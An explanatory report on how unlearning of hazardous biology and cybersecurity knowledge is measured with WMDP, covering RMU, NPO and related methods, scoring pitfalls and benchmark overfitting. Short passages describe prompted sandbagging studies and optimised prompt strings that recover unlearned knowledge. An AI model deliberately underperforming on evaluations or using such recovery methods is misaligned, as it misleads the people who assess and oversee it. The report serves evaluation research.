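| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
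| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 85.68% | 53.69% | 38.10% |

Every model does worse on the cloze subset, and Llama 3.1 drops the most, to 26 points below its score on all questions. This is partly because the models lose shortcuts, and partly because cloze scoring is harder in ways that have little to do with guessing. A model may know the fact but expect different words for it, so a wrong answer in more familiar phrasing can score higher than the right one. It may also know enough to recognise an answer but not enough to produce it. The ranking of the models changes too, with Llama 3.1 ahead of Tulu-3 on the robust questions but behind it on the cloze ones, so cloze scoring does more than remove guessing from the multiple-choice score.

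The filtered models score closest to chance under cloze scoring. The weakly filtered model scored 26.77% and a more strictly filtered one 24.44%, both within the range of about 22.4% to 27.6% that guessing would produce on 1,076 questions. In its summary, EleutherAI describes its best filters as bringing WMDP-Bio down to "near-random chance". This fits the cloze scores but not the 33.87% on the robust questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested a finer-grained filter, also found cloze scores around chance on the filtered subject and close to the unfiltered model's on the subjects to be kept.

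A cloze score near chance is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because models that know a good deal don't score very high either. Gemma-3 4B gets 52.42% on the robust questions but only 36.15% on the cloze subset. This leaves a narrow range of scores for distinguishing a model with some knowledge from one with none.

The choice of test method can change which safeguard looks better. EleutherAI compared its filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material. The aim is a low score, and the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on the robust multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models scored slightly lower on the cloze questions. Feng and colleagues found a larger gap between scoring methods when they added an optimised string of text to an unlearned model's prompts.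 By letter scoring, the model got 53.9% of WMDP-Bio right, almost as if unlearning had never happened. When they judged its written answers instead, it got 26.3%.

*DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, also drops the wrong options. It measures how improbable the correct answer's text is under the model, averaged over the tokens, and subtracts the same figure for an unfiltered model at the same stage of training. Without wrong options, guessing can't affect the result, and the measure can detect changes too small to alter which option a model would pick. But the number means little without an unfiltered model for comparison.

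### Low scores that mislead

A score of 25% is not always the right target for unlearning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check in which people read 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study started at 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left the other 20 alone, it would score

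(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%.

Reaching 25% would mean that the model had also lost knowledge worth keeping, or had stopped answering properly. The second possibility is easy to miss because a model that answers "A" to everything will score about 25% on any test that spreads its right answers evenly over four letters, whatever it knows. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25% before. Counting how often the model picks each letter exposes this problem, but shuffling the options does not, because the right answer comes first in 6 of the 24 possible orders, which is also 25%.

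*Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP-Bio, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after unlearning with NPO (negative preference optimisation). A model that had lost the knowledge should choose this option, but so should one that had become averse to answering in general, and the NPO model also often produced gibberish. The usual four-option test forces the unlearned models to pick an answer when they would usually decline.

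*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much a forced choice between letters can differ from a model's ordinary behaviour. Diffusion language models fill in a stretch of blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers put the same 100 cybersecurity questions to one of these models before and after edits of increasing strength. The unedited model left no answers empty, but after the strongest targeted edit, 91 were empty. Letter scoring would still have returned an A, B, C or D for every question by picking the most probable of the four letters, even though the model had almost no tendency to write any of them. If the probabilities of the four letters add up to nearly zero, the choice between them carries very little information.

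If the evaluator lets the model write freely and counts a missing answer as wrong, broken output pushes the score below chance. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods this way on two models. Llama 3 8B fell from 71.0% to 3.0% on WMDP-Bio after a method called LLMU. It got 59.4% of the questions it answered right, so it answered only about one question in twenty. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 14.6% overall and 39.1% on the questions it answered. The answered questions may have been the easier ones, so these figures don't show what the models knew about the rest, but they do show that a very low score can come mostly from missing answers.

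When the model has to choose an answer, a score well below chance usually points to hidden knowledge. Psychologists use the same principle to catch people who fake memory loss or poor eyesight. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (2019) that people with a real impairment score around chance, while people who fake one tend to avoid the right answer and score below it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the principle to language models.

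A score below chance can reveal withheld knowledge, but a score at chance cannot rule it out. Orthey and colleagues add that many fakers deliberately answer at random, and the test misses them. It can miss language models too. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested small models that were instructed to do badly, and none of the 12 conditions produced a score significantly below chance, according to the follow-up study *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). The models favoured particular letters instead.

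A model with no knowledge of biology can also get a low score by following a shortcut. If the longest option is right 46% of the time on WMDP-Bio, each of the other three is right 18% of the time on average. If unlearning left a model with a tendency to pick short answers, it could score about 18%, well below the range for blind guessing. Before taking such a score as a sign of hidden knowledge, an evaluator would need to check whether the model tends to pick options of a certain length.

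## How an unlearning method is trained and scored

Unlearning methods aim to make a model forget one corpus and retain another. They differ in how they turn these two aims into a loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with WMDP in 2024, is the clearest method to follow in detail, and papers from late 2026 still use it as a baseline.

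### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A token's activations at one layer form a vector, which has a direction and a length.

RMU trains the model to produce long arrows in a meaningless direction whenever it reads text like the forget corpus. The later layers can't make sense of them, so the model answers badly. The procedure needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training updates:

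1. Choose a layer, usually an early one.
2. Draw a random vector u, with each entry between 0 and 1, and rescale it to length 1. Keep the same u throughout training.
3. Multiply u by a number c. The result, c·u, is the target for activations on forget text.
4. Run the updated model on forget text and compute the forget loss, the average over tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖².
5. Run both copies on retain text and compute the retain loss, the average over tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖².
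6. Adjust the weights to reduce the total loss, L = L_forget + α × L_retain, and repeat with new text.

M(t) stands for a model's activations for token t at the chosen layer, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of their squared differences. The weight α sets how much the retain loss counts.

RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, and within them only the feed-forward parts, where Li and colleagues believe the model encodes its knowledge. The loss does not depend on the later layers, which saves memory on large models. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, RMU alternates between the two subjects from one update to the next.

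The settings vary a great deal between models, and developers have to search for them. Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B.

The random target came from an earlier version of the method, called CUT, which steered activations towards a direction associated with a novice's knowledge. Further tests showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger and that the direction didn't matter, so Li and colleagues replaced it with a random one. The direction has to stay the same, however. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain that drawing a new u at every step would push the activations in many unrelated directions and leave them close to where they started.

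RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, although its biology forget corpus includes the papers that the questions came from. For the retain corpus, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered retain corpora on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, because text too close to the forget corpus risked reteaching the model the knowledge that RMU had removed.

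### One training step in numbers

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the activation for a token of forget text is (3, −1), its forget loss is

(3 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 9 + 81 = 90.

The retain loss starts at zero because the two copies of the model are identical, so the total loss is also 90.

Suppose an update moves the activation a fifth of the way to the target, to (3.6, 0.8). The forget loss falls to 5.76 + 51.84 = 57.6. But the same weights also process ordinary text, so the update might shift the activation for a retain token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.3). The retain loss is then 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, which adds 120 to the total loss when multiplied by α = 1,200. The total rises to 177.6.

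If the retain token had moved only to (2.01, 1.03), the retain loss would be 0.001 and would add 1.2. The total would be 58.8, well below 90. Training therefore favours changes that move activations a long way on forget text and very little on other text. A smaller α makes forgetting easier but allows more damage elsewhere.

### The results from 2024

On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. By the formula for converting scores into knowledge, the model's knowledge of the biology answers fell from about 52% to about 8%. The MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 7.10.

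The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse than RMU. LLMU lowered biology accuracy only to 59.5%, and it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 44.7%. SCRUB, a method first developed for image classifiers, lowered biology accuracy to 43.8% but left a model that could hardly hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.43. RMU also worked on larger models. On Yi-34B, it lowered biology accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy from 72.6% to 70.6%.

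The method also works on subjects that aren't hazardous. Li and colleagues used it to unlearn physics, with open-licensed textbooks as the forget corpus. Physics scores dropped significantly, while scores on mathematics and on MMLU as a whole changed little.

RMU lowered scores on the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge it targets. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, although these are ordinary academic questions. Its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%, while college biology lost only about five points and college computer science one. Yi-34B lost even more, falling from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain corpus, Wikitext, which gives RMU little information about which specialist knowledge to keep.

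### Other unlearning objectives

**Gradient ascent.** Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. Gradient ascent does the opposite with the forget corpus, by minimising

log p(forget text).

This objective has no lowest value. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.1% counts for as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, so training keeps lowering the text's probability long after the model has stopped producing it, which damages the model's other abilities. Researchers usually add a retain term to limit this damage. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain corpus, multiplied by a constant. Another version penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities and the original model's on that corpus.

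**Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents NPO as a simple replacement for the gradient ascent loss. It adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answers, which here are the forget texts. If p is the probability of a forget text under the updated model and p₀ its probability under the original, the loss is

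(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as p shrinks, so the push to go further fades. With β = 1, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start, 18% as strong once p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, and 2% as strong at a hundredth. A very small β turns NPO back into gradient ascent.

**Circuit breaking.** This method also acts on activations, but it has no fixed target. Its forget loss is the cosine similarity between the updated and original activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values count as 0. In the two-dimensional example, training could reduce the loss to 0 by turning (3, −1) into (1, 3), which is at right angles to it. A retain loss similar to RMU's keeps activations on other text in place.

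In **self-distillation**, the model learns to imitate an edited version of its own predictions. The unlearning survey by Li, Geng and colleagues describes a method that picks out the key words in the forget text, mostly names and nouns, and subtracts a constant from the raw scores the original model gives them. Suppose a model completing a sentence about bread gives raw scores of 4 to "yeast" and 2 each to "salt" and "water". These correspond to probabilities of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Subtracting 4 from the score for "yeast" lowers its probability to about 6%, and training then moves the model towards the new probabilities. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite stopping point.

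Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) has a related objective. It compares the model's predictions when a prompt presents the writer as an expert with those when a prompt presents the writer as a novice, and trains the model to avoid the words that signal expertise. RMU and NPO also have many variants. For example, Adaptive RMU sets the length of the target according to the size of the original activations, which helps it work at more layers.

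### The same test in 2026

Researchers still test new unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a model released in 2023. Eight 2026 papers described in this section ran WMDP on it, and four of them, including *UnlearningSoup* (2026), used no other model for that benchmark. The eight are not a systematic sample of the field, but *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows why researchers keep using the model. It chose Zephyr-7B because the published baselines use it, so the researchers could copy those results instead of running the older methods again.

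RMU's results vary widely, even on a shared model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested the weights that the RMU researchers published. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported RMU as a baseline for their new methods.

| RMU on Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
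|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Diamant and colleagues | 65.9% → 31.7% | 41.8% → 30.4% | 58.7% → 57.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 64.6% → 25.6% | 39.2% → 28.8% | 58.5% → 49.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.5% → 40.9% | 44.5% → 30.4% | 60.8% → 42.4% |

The published weights give nearly the same results as in 2024. In the other two papers, RMU lowers the model's MMLU score by 9 and 18 points, and in the last it also removes much less biology knowledge. The original model's cybersecurity score varies by five points between papers, so some of the differences come from how researchers run the test. The rest probably come from RMU's settings.

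The choice of baseline affects which method looks best. Wang and colleagues' method, UUE, scored 37.0% on biology, 33.8% on cybersecurity and 48.7% on MMLU. UUE compares well with their own RMU baseline on biology and MMLU, but the published RMU weights do better on all three. The method of Yang and colleagues scored 25.7% on biology, 27.4% on cybersecurity and 52.6% on MMLU. It removes more hazardous knowledge than the published RMU weights, but its MMLU score is about five points lower, so which is better depends on how much general ability a developer will give up.

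One way around this is to tune every method until the models forget equally well, then compare how much general knowledge they keep. *SAUL* (2026) did this on Zephyr-7B with four methods, none of them RMU, and brought their average WMDP scores to within half a point of one another, near 25%. Three of the models scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, but the fourth scored 41.4%. The methods differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which feature caused the lower score.

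Results on Zephyr-7B may not carry over to other models either. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 methods to four models and measured how much each one changed the weights' sensitivity, meaning how strongly the model's errors on a text respond to small changes in each weight. On Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four, RMU changed almost nothing. On Zephyr-7B, it changed how the model processes harmless text from the same field at least as much as how it processes the forget text.

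### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Diamant and colleagues examined that neighbouring knowledge directly. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories for biology and 25 for cybersecurity, then write four safe, expert-level questions for each category. The 100 biology questions cover the same topics as WMDP without the hazardous content. The researchers scored RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Zephyr-7B. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad removes from each forget update the part that would interfere with the retain corpus.

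| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 58.7% | 98% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 26% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 28% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 36% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 47% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 67% |

RMU's MMLU score fell by one point, while its score on the safe questions fell by 51 points. Its average for high school and college biology in MMLU fell by only about three points. The five methods rank in the same order in the first and last columns, though their MMLU scores don't follow that order. The more hazardous knowledge a method appeared to remove, the more safe knowledge it also removed.

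These questions have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set. The original model scored 98%, which suggests that the questions are easy or that their options give the answers away. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points either way. The fall from 98% to 47% is far too large to be due to chance, but nobody knows how much of it was avoidable, because a model that had never seen the forget corpus might also do badly on questions so close to it. Measuring that would require a retrained control.

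Ataee and Triantafillou found a similar pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. RMU removed 48% of the model's original accuracy on WMDP and 28% of its accuracy on three nearby MMLU subjects: virology, college biology and computer security. Adaptive RMU removed 54% and 49%, respectively. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the nearby subjects slightly more than on WMDP. Their measure of weight sensitivity often disagreed with these accuracy figures, so it is better suited to choosing models for further testing than to judging damage.

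A model's accuracy on harmless questions can also drop because of other text in the prompt. Diamant and colleagues put WMDP questions and answers before the safe biology questions. The original Zephyr-7B still scored 99%, but the score of the model trained with RMU fell from 47% to 26%. When the preceding examples were safe, the models trained with RMU and three of the other methods scored exactly 25%, the score for always choosing the same letter. The exception was ELM, whose score rose to 93%, which suggests that it had suppressed the safe knowledge without removing it.

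*RA$^2$* (2026) builds this kind of interference into its tests. One test puts a WMDP question before an unrelated MMLU question, such as one about abstract algebra, and scores only the second answer. Another replaces just one wrong option in an ordinary medical question with the name of a virus. An ideal unlearned model would do as well on both tests as it did before unlearning. This matters to users because a doctor might mention a virus at the start of a long conversation and then ask about something else.

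All these tests require researchers to guess where the damage will be. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) automates the search by training a second model to write questions that an unlearned model answers badly, while a third model judges the answers. The second model earns the largest reward when a valid question produces gibberish. This method can find losses that no existing benchmark covers, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

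### Changes in behaviour

RMU's target can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the forget corpus. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness. To find the truthfulness vector, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell true answers from false ones. They then added this vector to the model's original activations on the WMDP forget text instead of replacing those activations.

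On Zephyr-7B, training with the truth vector lowered the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores from 54.4% to 28.2% and MMLU from 58.4% to 54.9%. A random vector gave similar results, 25.6% and 55.9%. But the truth vector also raised the score on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 39.0% to 44.9%. With the random vector, the score was 38.4%.

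The effect can also be harmful. When Dang and colleagues used a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment, the share of negative film reviews that Zephyr-7B labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9%. With a random vector, it fell only to 77.1%. The two models' average WMDP scores were about one point apart, as were their MMLU scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice that one model could no longer reliably recognise negative reviews.

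Ordinary RMU is less likely to have such effects because a random direction rarely lines up with a meaningful one. A bound proved by Dang and colleagues implies that, with 4,096 activations, a uniformly random direction has a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05 with any given concept's direction at least 98.8% of the time. The bound doesn't strictly apply to the original RMU recipe, because all the entries of its u are positive, but the small changes with random vectors suggest that the risk is low.

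### Reading the forget score and MMLU together

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's scores to 24.7% on biology and 24.3% on cybersecurity, both close to chance. Its MMLU score also fell from 60.8% to 24.3%, so the method had ruined the model. Adding a retain term raised MMLU only to 27.1%. Yang and colleagues got 44.4% on MMLU with the same kind of objective, so the outcome depends heavily on the settings.

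When a model's accuracy falls to near chance on WMDP and stays the same on MMLU, the model can still read a four-option question and pick an answer, so the training has lowered its performance mainly on the tested subjects and closely related ones. Many methods fail to achieve this useful result.

The two scores still cannot show that the knowledge has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes a method that redirects the model's activations while it is running and leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score from 58.9% to 58.1%. These scores are about as good as RMU's, but anyone who switched off the redirection would have the original model back.

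RMU changes the weights in only three layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and when they fine-tuned a related model, its cybersecurity knowledge came back.

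## When the benchmark is also the target

Researchers use WMDP to judge unlearning methods, and many also use it to build them. If the test questions helped shape a method, its score on them is weaker evidence of how it would do on any others. A question set can become a target in four ways:

1. Researchers train the model on the questions themselves.
2. They train it on the texts that the questions came from.
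3. They try many settings and keep the one with the best score.
4. They compare methods by the score, then publish and improve the winners.

Training on the questions is the most direct way to undermine a test, because a model can learn to miss 1,273 particular answers and keep everything else it knows about the subject. Benchmarks are meant for comparing methods, but after years of comparisons the methods that remain in use may be the ones that happen to suit the benchmark.

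### Training on the questions

Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of RMU's training because they wanted a method that could remove a whole domain of knowledge by training on a limited sample of it.

*EvoMU* (2026), which compares candidate loss functions for unlearning, uses the WMDP biology questions as its forget set. It trains on prompts made from each question and its options, then measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the same questions. That drop can't show whether the model would fail a biology question it had not trained on.

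Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and try to recognise forbidden questions as they arrive. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined one called ECO, which uses a classifier to pick out questions on the forbidden subject, then corrupts the numerical form in which the model receives them. In the version examined, the classifier had been trained on the benchmark's questions, not the forget corpus. The usual testing software puts a line before each question that names its subject. The classifier relied on the word "college" in that line, which generally appeared in the names of MMLU subjects but not WMDP subjects. Without the line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, worse than chance.

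Thaker and colleagues then trained their own classifier. When trained on the WMDP forget corpus, it did no better than chance on the questions, probably because scraped articles look nothing like multiple-choice items. When trained on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions, it lowered the biology score on the other half to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%. It was much weaker on cybersecurity, where the score was 39.8%, against 28.2% for RMU.

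The classifier removed nothing from the model's weights, yet it passed the biology test on questions it had never seen. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions therefore cannot detect a method that has learned to recognise the benchmark's style.

### Where the corpora came from

The papers in the biology forget corpus, including those used to write the WMDP questions, come from PubMed, a biomedical literature database. Li and colleagues left these papers out of their biology retain corpus and used keywords to exclude the topics of the questions. The questions therefore influenced both corpora, although RMU does not use this retain corpus.

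The link is weaker in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents, for about twenty phrases related to the questions' topics. They then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail on attacking systems, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. They don't describe writing any questions from these passages.

Training on the source papers is legitimate, since Li and colleagues disclose it and papers that experts consulted when writing questions on a subject are a sensible sample of that subject. But it makes the result harder to interpret. A model that fails a question after unlearning the paper that contains the answer may have lost only what was in that paper, and might still answer an attacker's question about something from another one. Researchers could check this by unlearning half of the papers and testing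 the model on questions from the other half, but they can't at present because no public list matches the questions to their papers.

The corpora also suit RMU better than other methods. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found them difficult to use with anything else, especially in biology. The paper instead used questions and answers that Google's Gemini Flash model wrote from passages in the corpora as training data, which therefore resembled the test in form as well as content. It also compared several combinations of datasets to find the best balance between forgetting and retention, then tested on every WMDP question in the subject.

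### How much of the test the corpus teaches

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how well the corpora match the questions. Their unlearning method, also called SHRED, picks out the words in a forget text that are hardest for the model to predict, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. It trains the model to make those words less likely and to leave its other predictions alone. This kind of method depends on the forget text containing the tested facts. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only about three to five points, and the researchers suspected the corpus was partly responsible.

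The researchers took the correct answer to each question, kept its words of seven or more characters, except common ones, and searched the corpus for them. For 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, at least one of these words appeared in the corpus. These rates fit the origins of the two corpora, but a shared word does not show that a corpus contains the knowledge a question tests. The biology corpus is also so large that many technical words would appear by chance, and the researchers did not inspect any of the biology matches.

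They inspected five of the cybersecurity matches, and four were accidental. One question asked where a program should place a safety marker in memory. Its answer contained the word "address", which matched a passage about the hardware addresses that identify devices on a network. In another, "special" matched "specially". The fifth question had a real connection to the corpus. It asked for the first command in setting up a piece of software, and the corpus showed the same command with a different option.

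Hu and colleagues concluded that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Their own figures give slightly less, because a fifth of the 46.1% that matched is 9.2%, or about 183 of the 1,987 questions. To reach 10–15%, between 22% and 33% of the matches would have to be real.

The small sample is a bigger problem. If one of the five sampled matches is real, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, at 95% confidence, so the corpus could teach almost none of the questions or as many as a third of them. Even this range assumes a random sample, but the researchers took the first five matches they came to. A random sample of 200 with the same rate of real matches would estimate the share of questions taught to within about two and a half percentage points either way.

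Hu and colleagues treat 46.1% as an upper limit, which isn't quite right. The search ignored short words, so it would miss an answer such as "port 80" even if the corpus explained it. They also had some reason to favour a low estimate, since it helps explain their own method's small effect.

The estimate affects how to interpret RMU's result, a fall of 15.8 points in Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score. Suppose that the corpus teaches 15% of the questions and that the model originally knew all of those answers. If it forgot them and guessed instead, its accuracy on them would fall from 100% to 25%, and its overall score would fall by

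0.15 × 75 = 11.25 points.

The rest of RMU's effect would have to come from questions that the corpus does not teach. More likely, the model knew the answers that the corpus does teach no better than the others. It would then lose only 0.15 × (44 − 25), or about 2.9 points, close to what SHRED achieved. But if the corpus teaches a third of the questions, accuracy could fall by nearly 25 points under the most generous assumption, more than enough to explain RMU's whole effect.

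A larger drop could therefore mean that a method removed more of the knowledge in the corpus, or that it disrupted the model's handling of the whole domain. Hu and colleagues think RMU does the latter. A developer worried about misuse might welcome that, because attackers won't limit themselves to facts in the forget corpus. But it also damages harmless knowledge, as in the 51-point fall that Diamant and colleagues found on safe biology questions.

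### How little of the corpus is enough

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the forget corpus an unlearning method needs. WMDP supplies about 25,000 articles, but the standard RMU recipe uses only the first 600 for each subject. Pal and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on random selections from those 600. They use "coreset" to mean a small selection that works as well as the full set.

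| Articles in the forget set | Passes through the set (RMU) | Biology after RMU | Cybersecurity after RMU | Biology after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 64.7% | 44.5% | 64.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 28.0% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 27.6% | 26.0% | 25.5% |
| 600 | 1 | 30.5% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Thirty articles worked about as well as 600. General ability was also similar, with MMLU scores after RMU on biology of 56.7% for 30 articles and 57.5% for 600. The smaller sets needed more passes, so the model processed 600 articles in every run, counting repeats. With enough passes, RMU did well even with six articles. Three elaborate methods of choosing the articles were hardly better than random selection.

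Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each selection that were most relevant to the subject. They then ran RMU on those words alone, in their original order. This produced most of the fall in the biology score.

Thirty articles are very unlikely to contain the answers to the hundreds of biology questions that Zephyr-7B could answer before unlearning. The articles seem to serve mainly as examples of the kind of text to disrupt. This makes sense for RMU, given its meaningless target, but is more surprising for NPO, which lowers the probability of particular texts.

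The score fell even though a random set of thirty articles can include the sources of only a few questions, which makes the use of source papers less worrying. But the result also supports the idea that these methods disrupt a whole domain instead of removing particular facts. Pal and colleagues suggest that the articles overlap so much that each adds little, and they consider the benchmark task surprisingly simple.

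The researchers also checked whether models unlearned on a small set of articles were like those unlearned on all 600 in other ways. When they blended the weights of one model of each kind, the WMDP score stayed about the same at every mixture, which suggests that both runs had reached similar solutions. Optimised prompts recovered similar amounts of knowledge, raising the biology score to 52.3% for the model trained on 600 articles and 48.7% for the one trained on 30. However, later fine-tuning on unrelated material sometimes undid the unlearning faster in models trained on small sets.

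### Questions that mix forget and retain content

The standard tests keep the questions a model should fail separate from the ones it should still answer, so a method can score well by detecting which kind of question it has received. Real questions often mix the two kinds of content. For example, someone who asks whether Botox helps with migraines is asking about an ordinary treatment that is also a potent toxin.

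Thaker and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, by asking about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same prompt. In their example, a retrained control made up an answer about the forgotten author and answered correctly about the retained one, while the unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. One refused to answer either question, and another, ECO, answered both correctly.

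They also changed the MMLU questions that WMDP studies use to measure retained ability, replacing one wrong option in each with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget corpus. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the RMU model's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra training to resist attacks scored below chance in every category.

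Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) expanded these tests into a benchmark called BLUR. When they replaced a wrong option with a random keyword from the forget corpus, the RMU model's MMLU score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points, mostly upward. The researchers think these methods had made the forget keywords so improbable that the models could easily rule out the new option. This kind of question therefore exposes a weakness of RMU, not of unlearning as a whole.

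BLUR also pairs open-ended WMDP questions with ordinary college questions. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the college question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. Adding a WMDP question to the college question lowered the score from 0.19 to 0.06 for NPO and from 0.33 to 0.10 for SCRUB.

These drops probably overstate the damage because there is no score for the original model on the combined prompts, and that model may also word its answers differently when asked two questions at once. In one published example, it gave one version of Euler's theorem when asked about it alone and another in the combined prompt. The TOFU test is more convincing because it has a retrained control.

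Jeung, Yoon and colleagues point out in *DUSK* that the control, a model retrained on the retain texts alone, would still know anything that appears in both the forget and retain texts. Unlearning should therefore remove only the knowledge specific to the forget texts. The WMDP biology papers contain a great deal of ordinary biology that other papers also teach, so a model that fails on all of it has lost knowledge that the control would still have.

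One response is to train on mixed prompts, which combine questions the model should no longer answer (forget questions) with questions it should. *SEPS* (2025) found that some methods erased both kinds of content once a forget question appeared in the prompt, while others broke down when a prompt contained several questions. It included both kinds of question in the training objective, and the resulting models could handle up to eight in one prompt. This helps users, but it also makes mixed prompts a training target, so a further test would need a form of mixing that the model was not trained on.

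### Tuning and choosing by the score

Every unlearning method has settings to choose. For RMU, Li and colleagues tried layers from the third to the last, several weights for the retain loss, and 150, 300 or 500 training batches. They also tuned the rival methods, trying 36 combinations of settings for LLMU and 36 for SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget corpus. They plotted the results as WMDP and MMLU accuracy, the same measures they used for the final comparison.

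Later papers use similar procedures. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) chose its TOFU settings by balancing the benchmark's own measures of forgetting and retained ability. For NPO on WMDP, *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) searched over two settings and kept the model whose performance was closest to that of the original Zephyr-7B. For RMU, it tried retain weights between 1 and 10, whereas Li and colleagues had used 1,200. Other settings differed too, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but choices like these help explain why RMU's published results vary so much.

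Luck in the search for settings is a minor problem. If 36 settings all had a true accuracy of 30%, the lowest of 36 independent results on the 1,273 biology questions would be around 27%. A difference of about three points can't explain a fall from 64% to 31%, but it could easily decide which of two similar methods appears better, since published results often differ by only a few points.

A search can also favour settings that exploit the test's format, such as one that makes the model answer "A" to nearly every WMDP question. MMLU has the same multiple-choice format, but its score would fall sharply and reveal the problem only if the model also answered "A" to ordinary questions.

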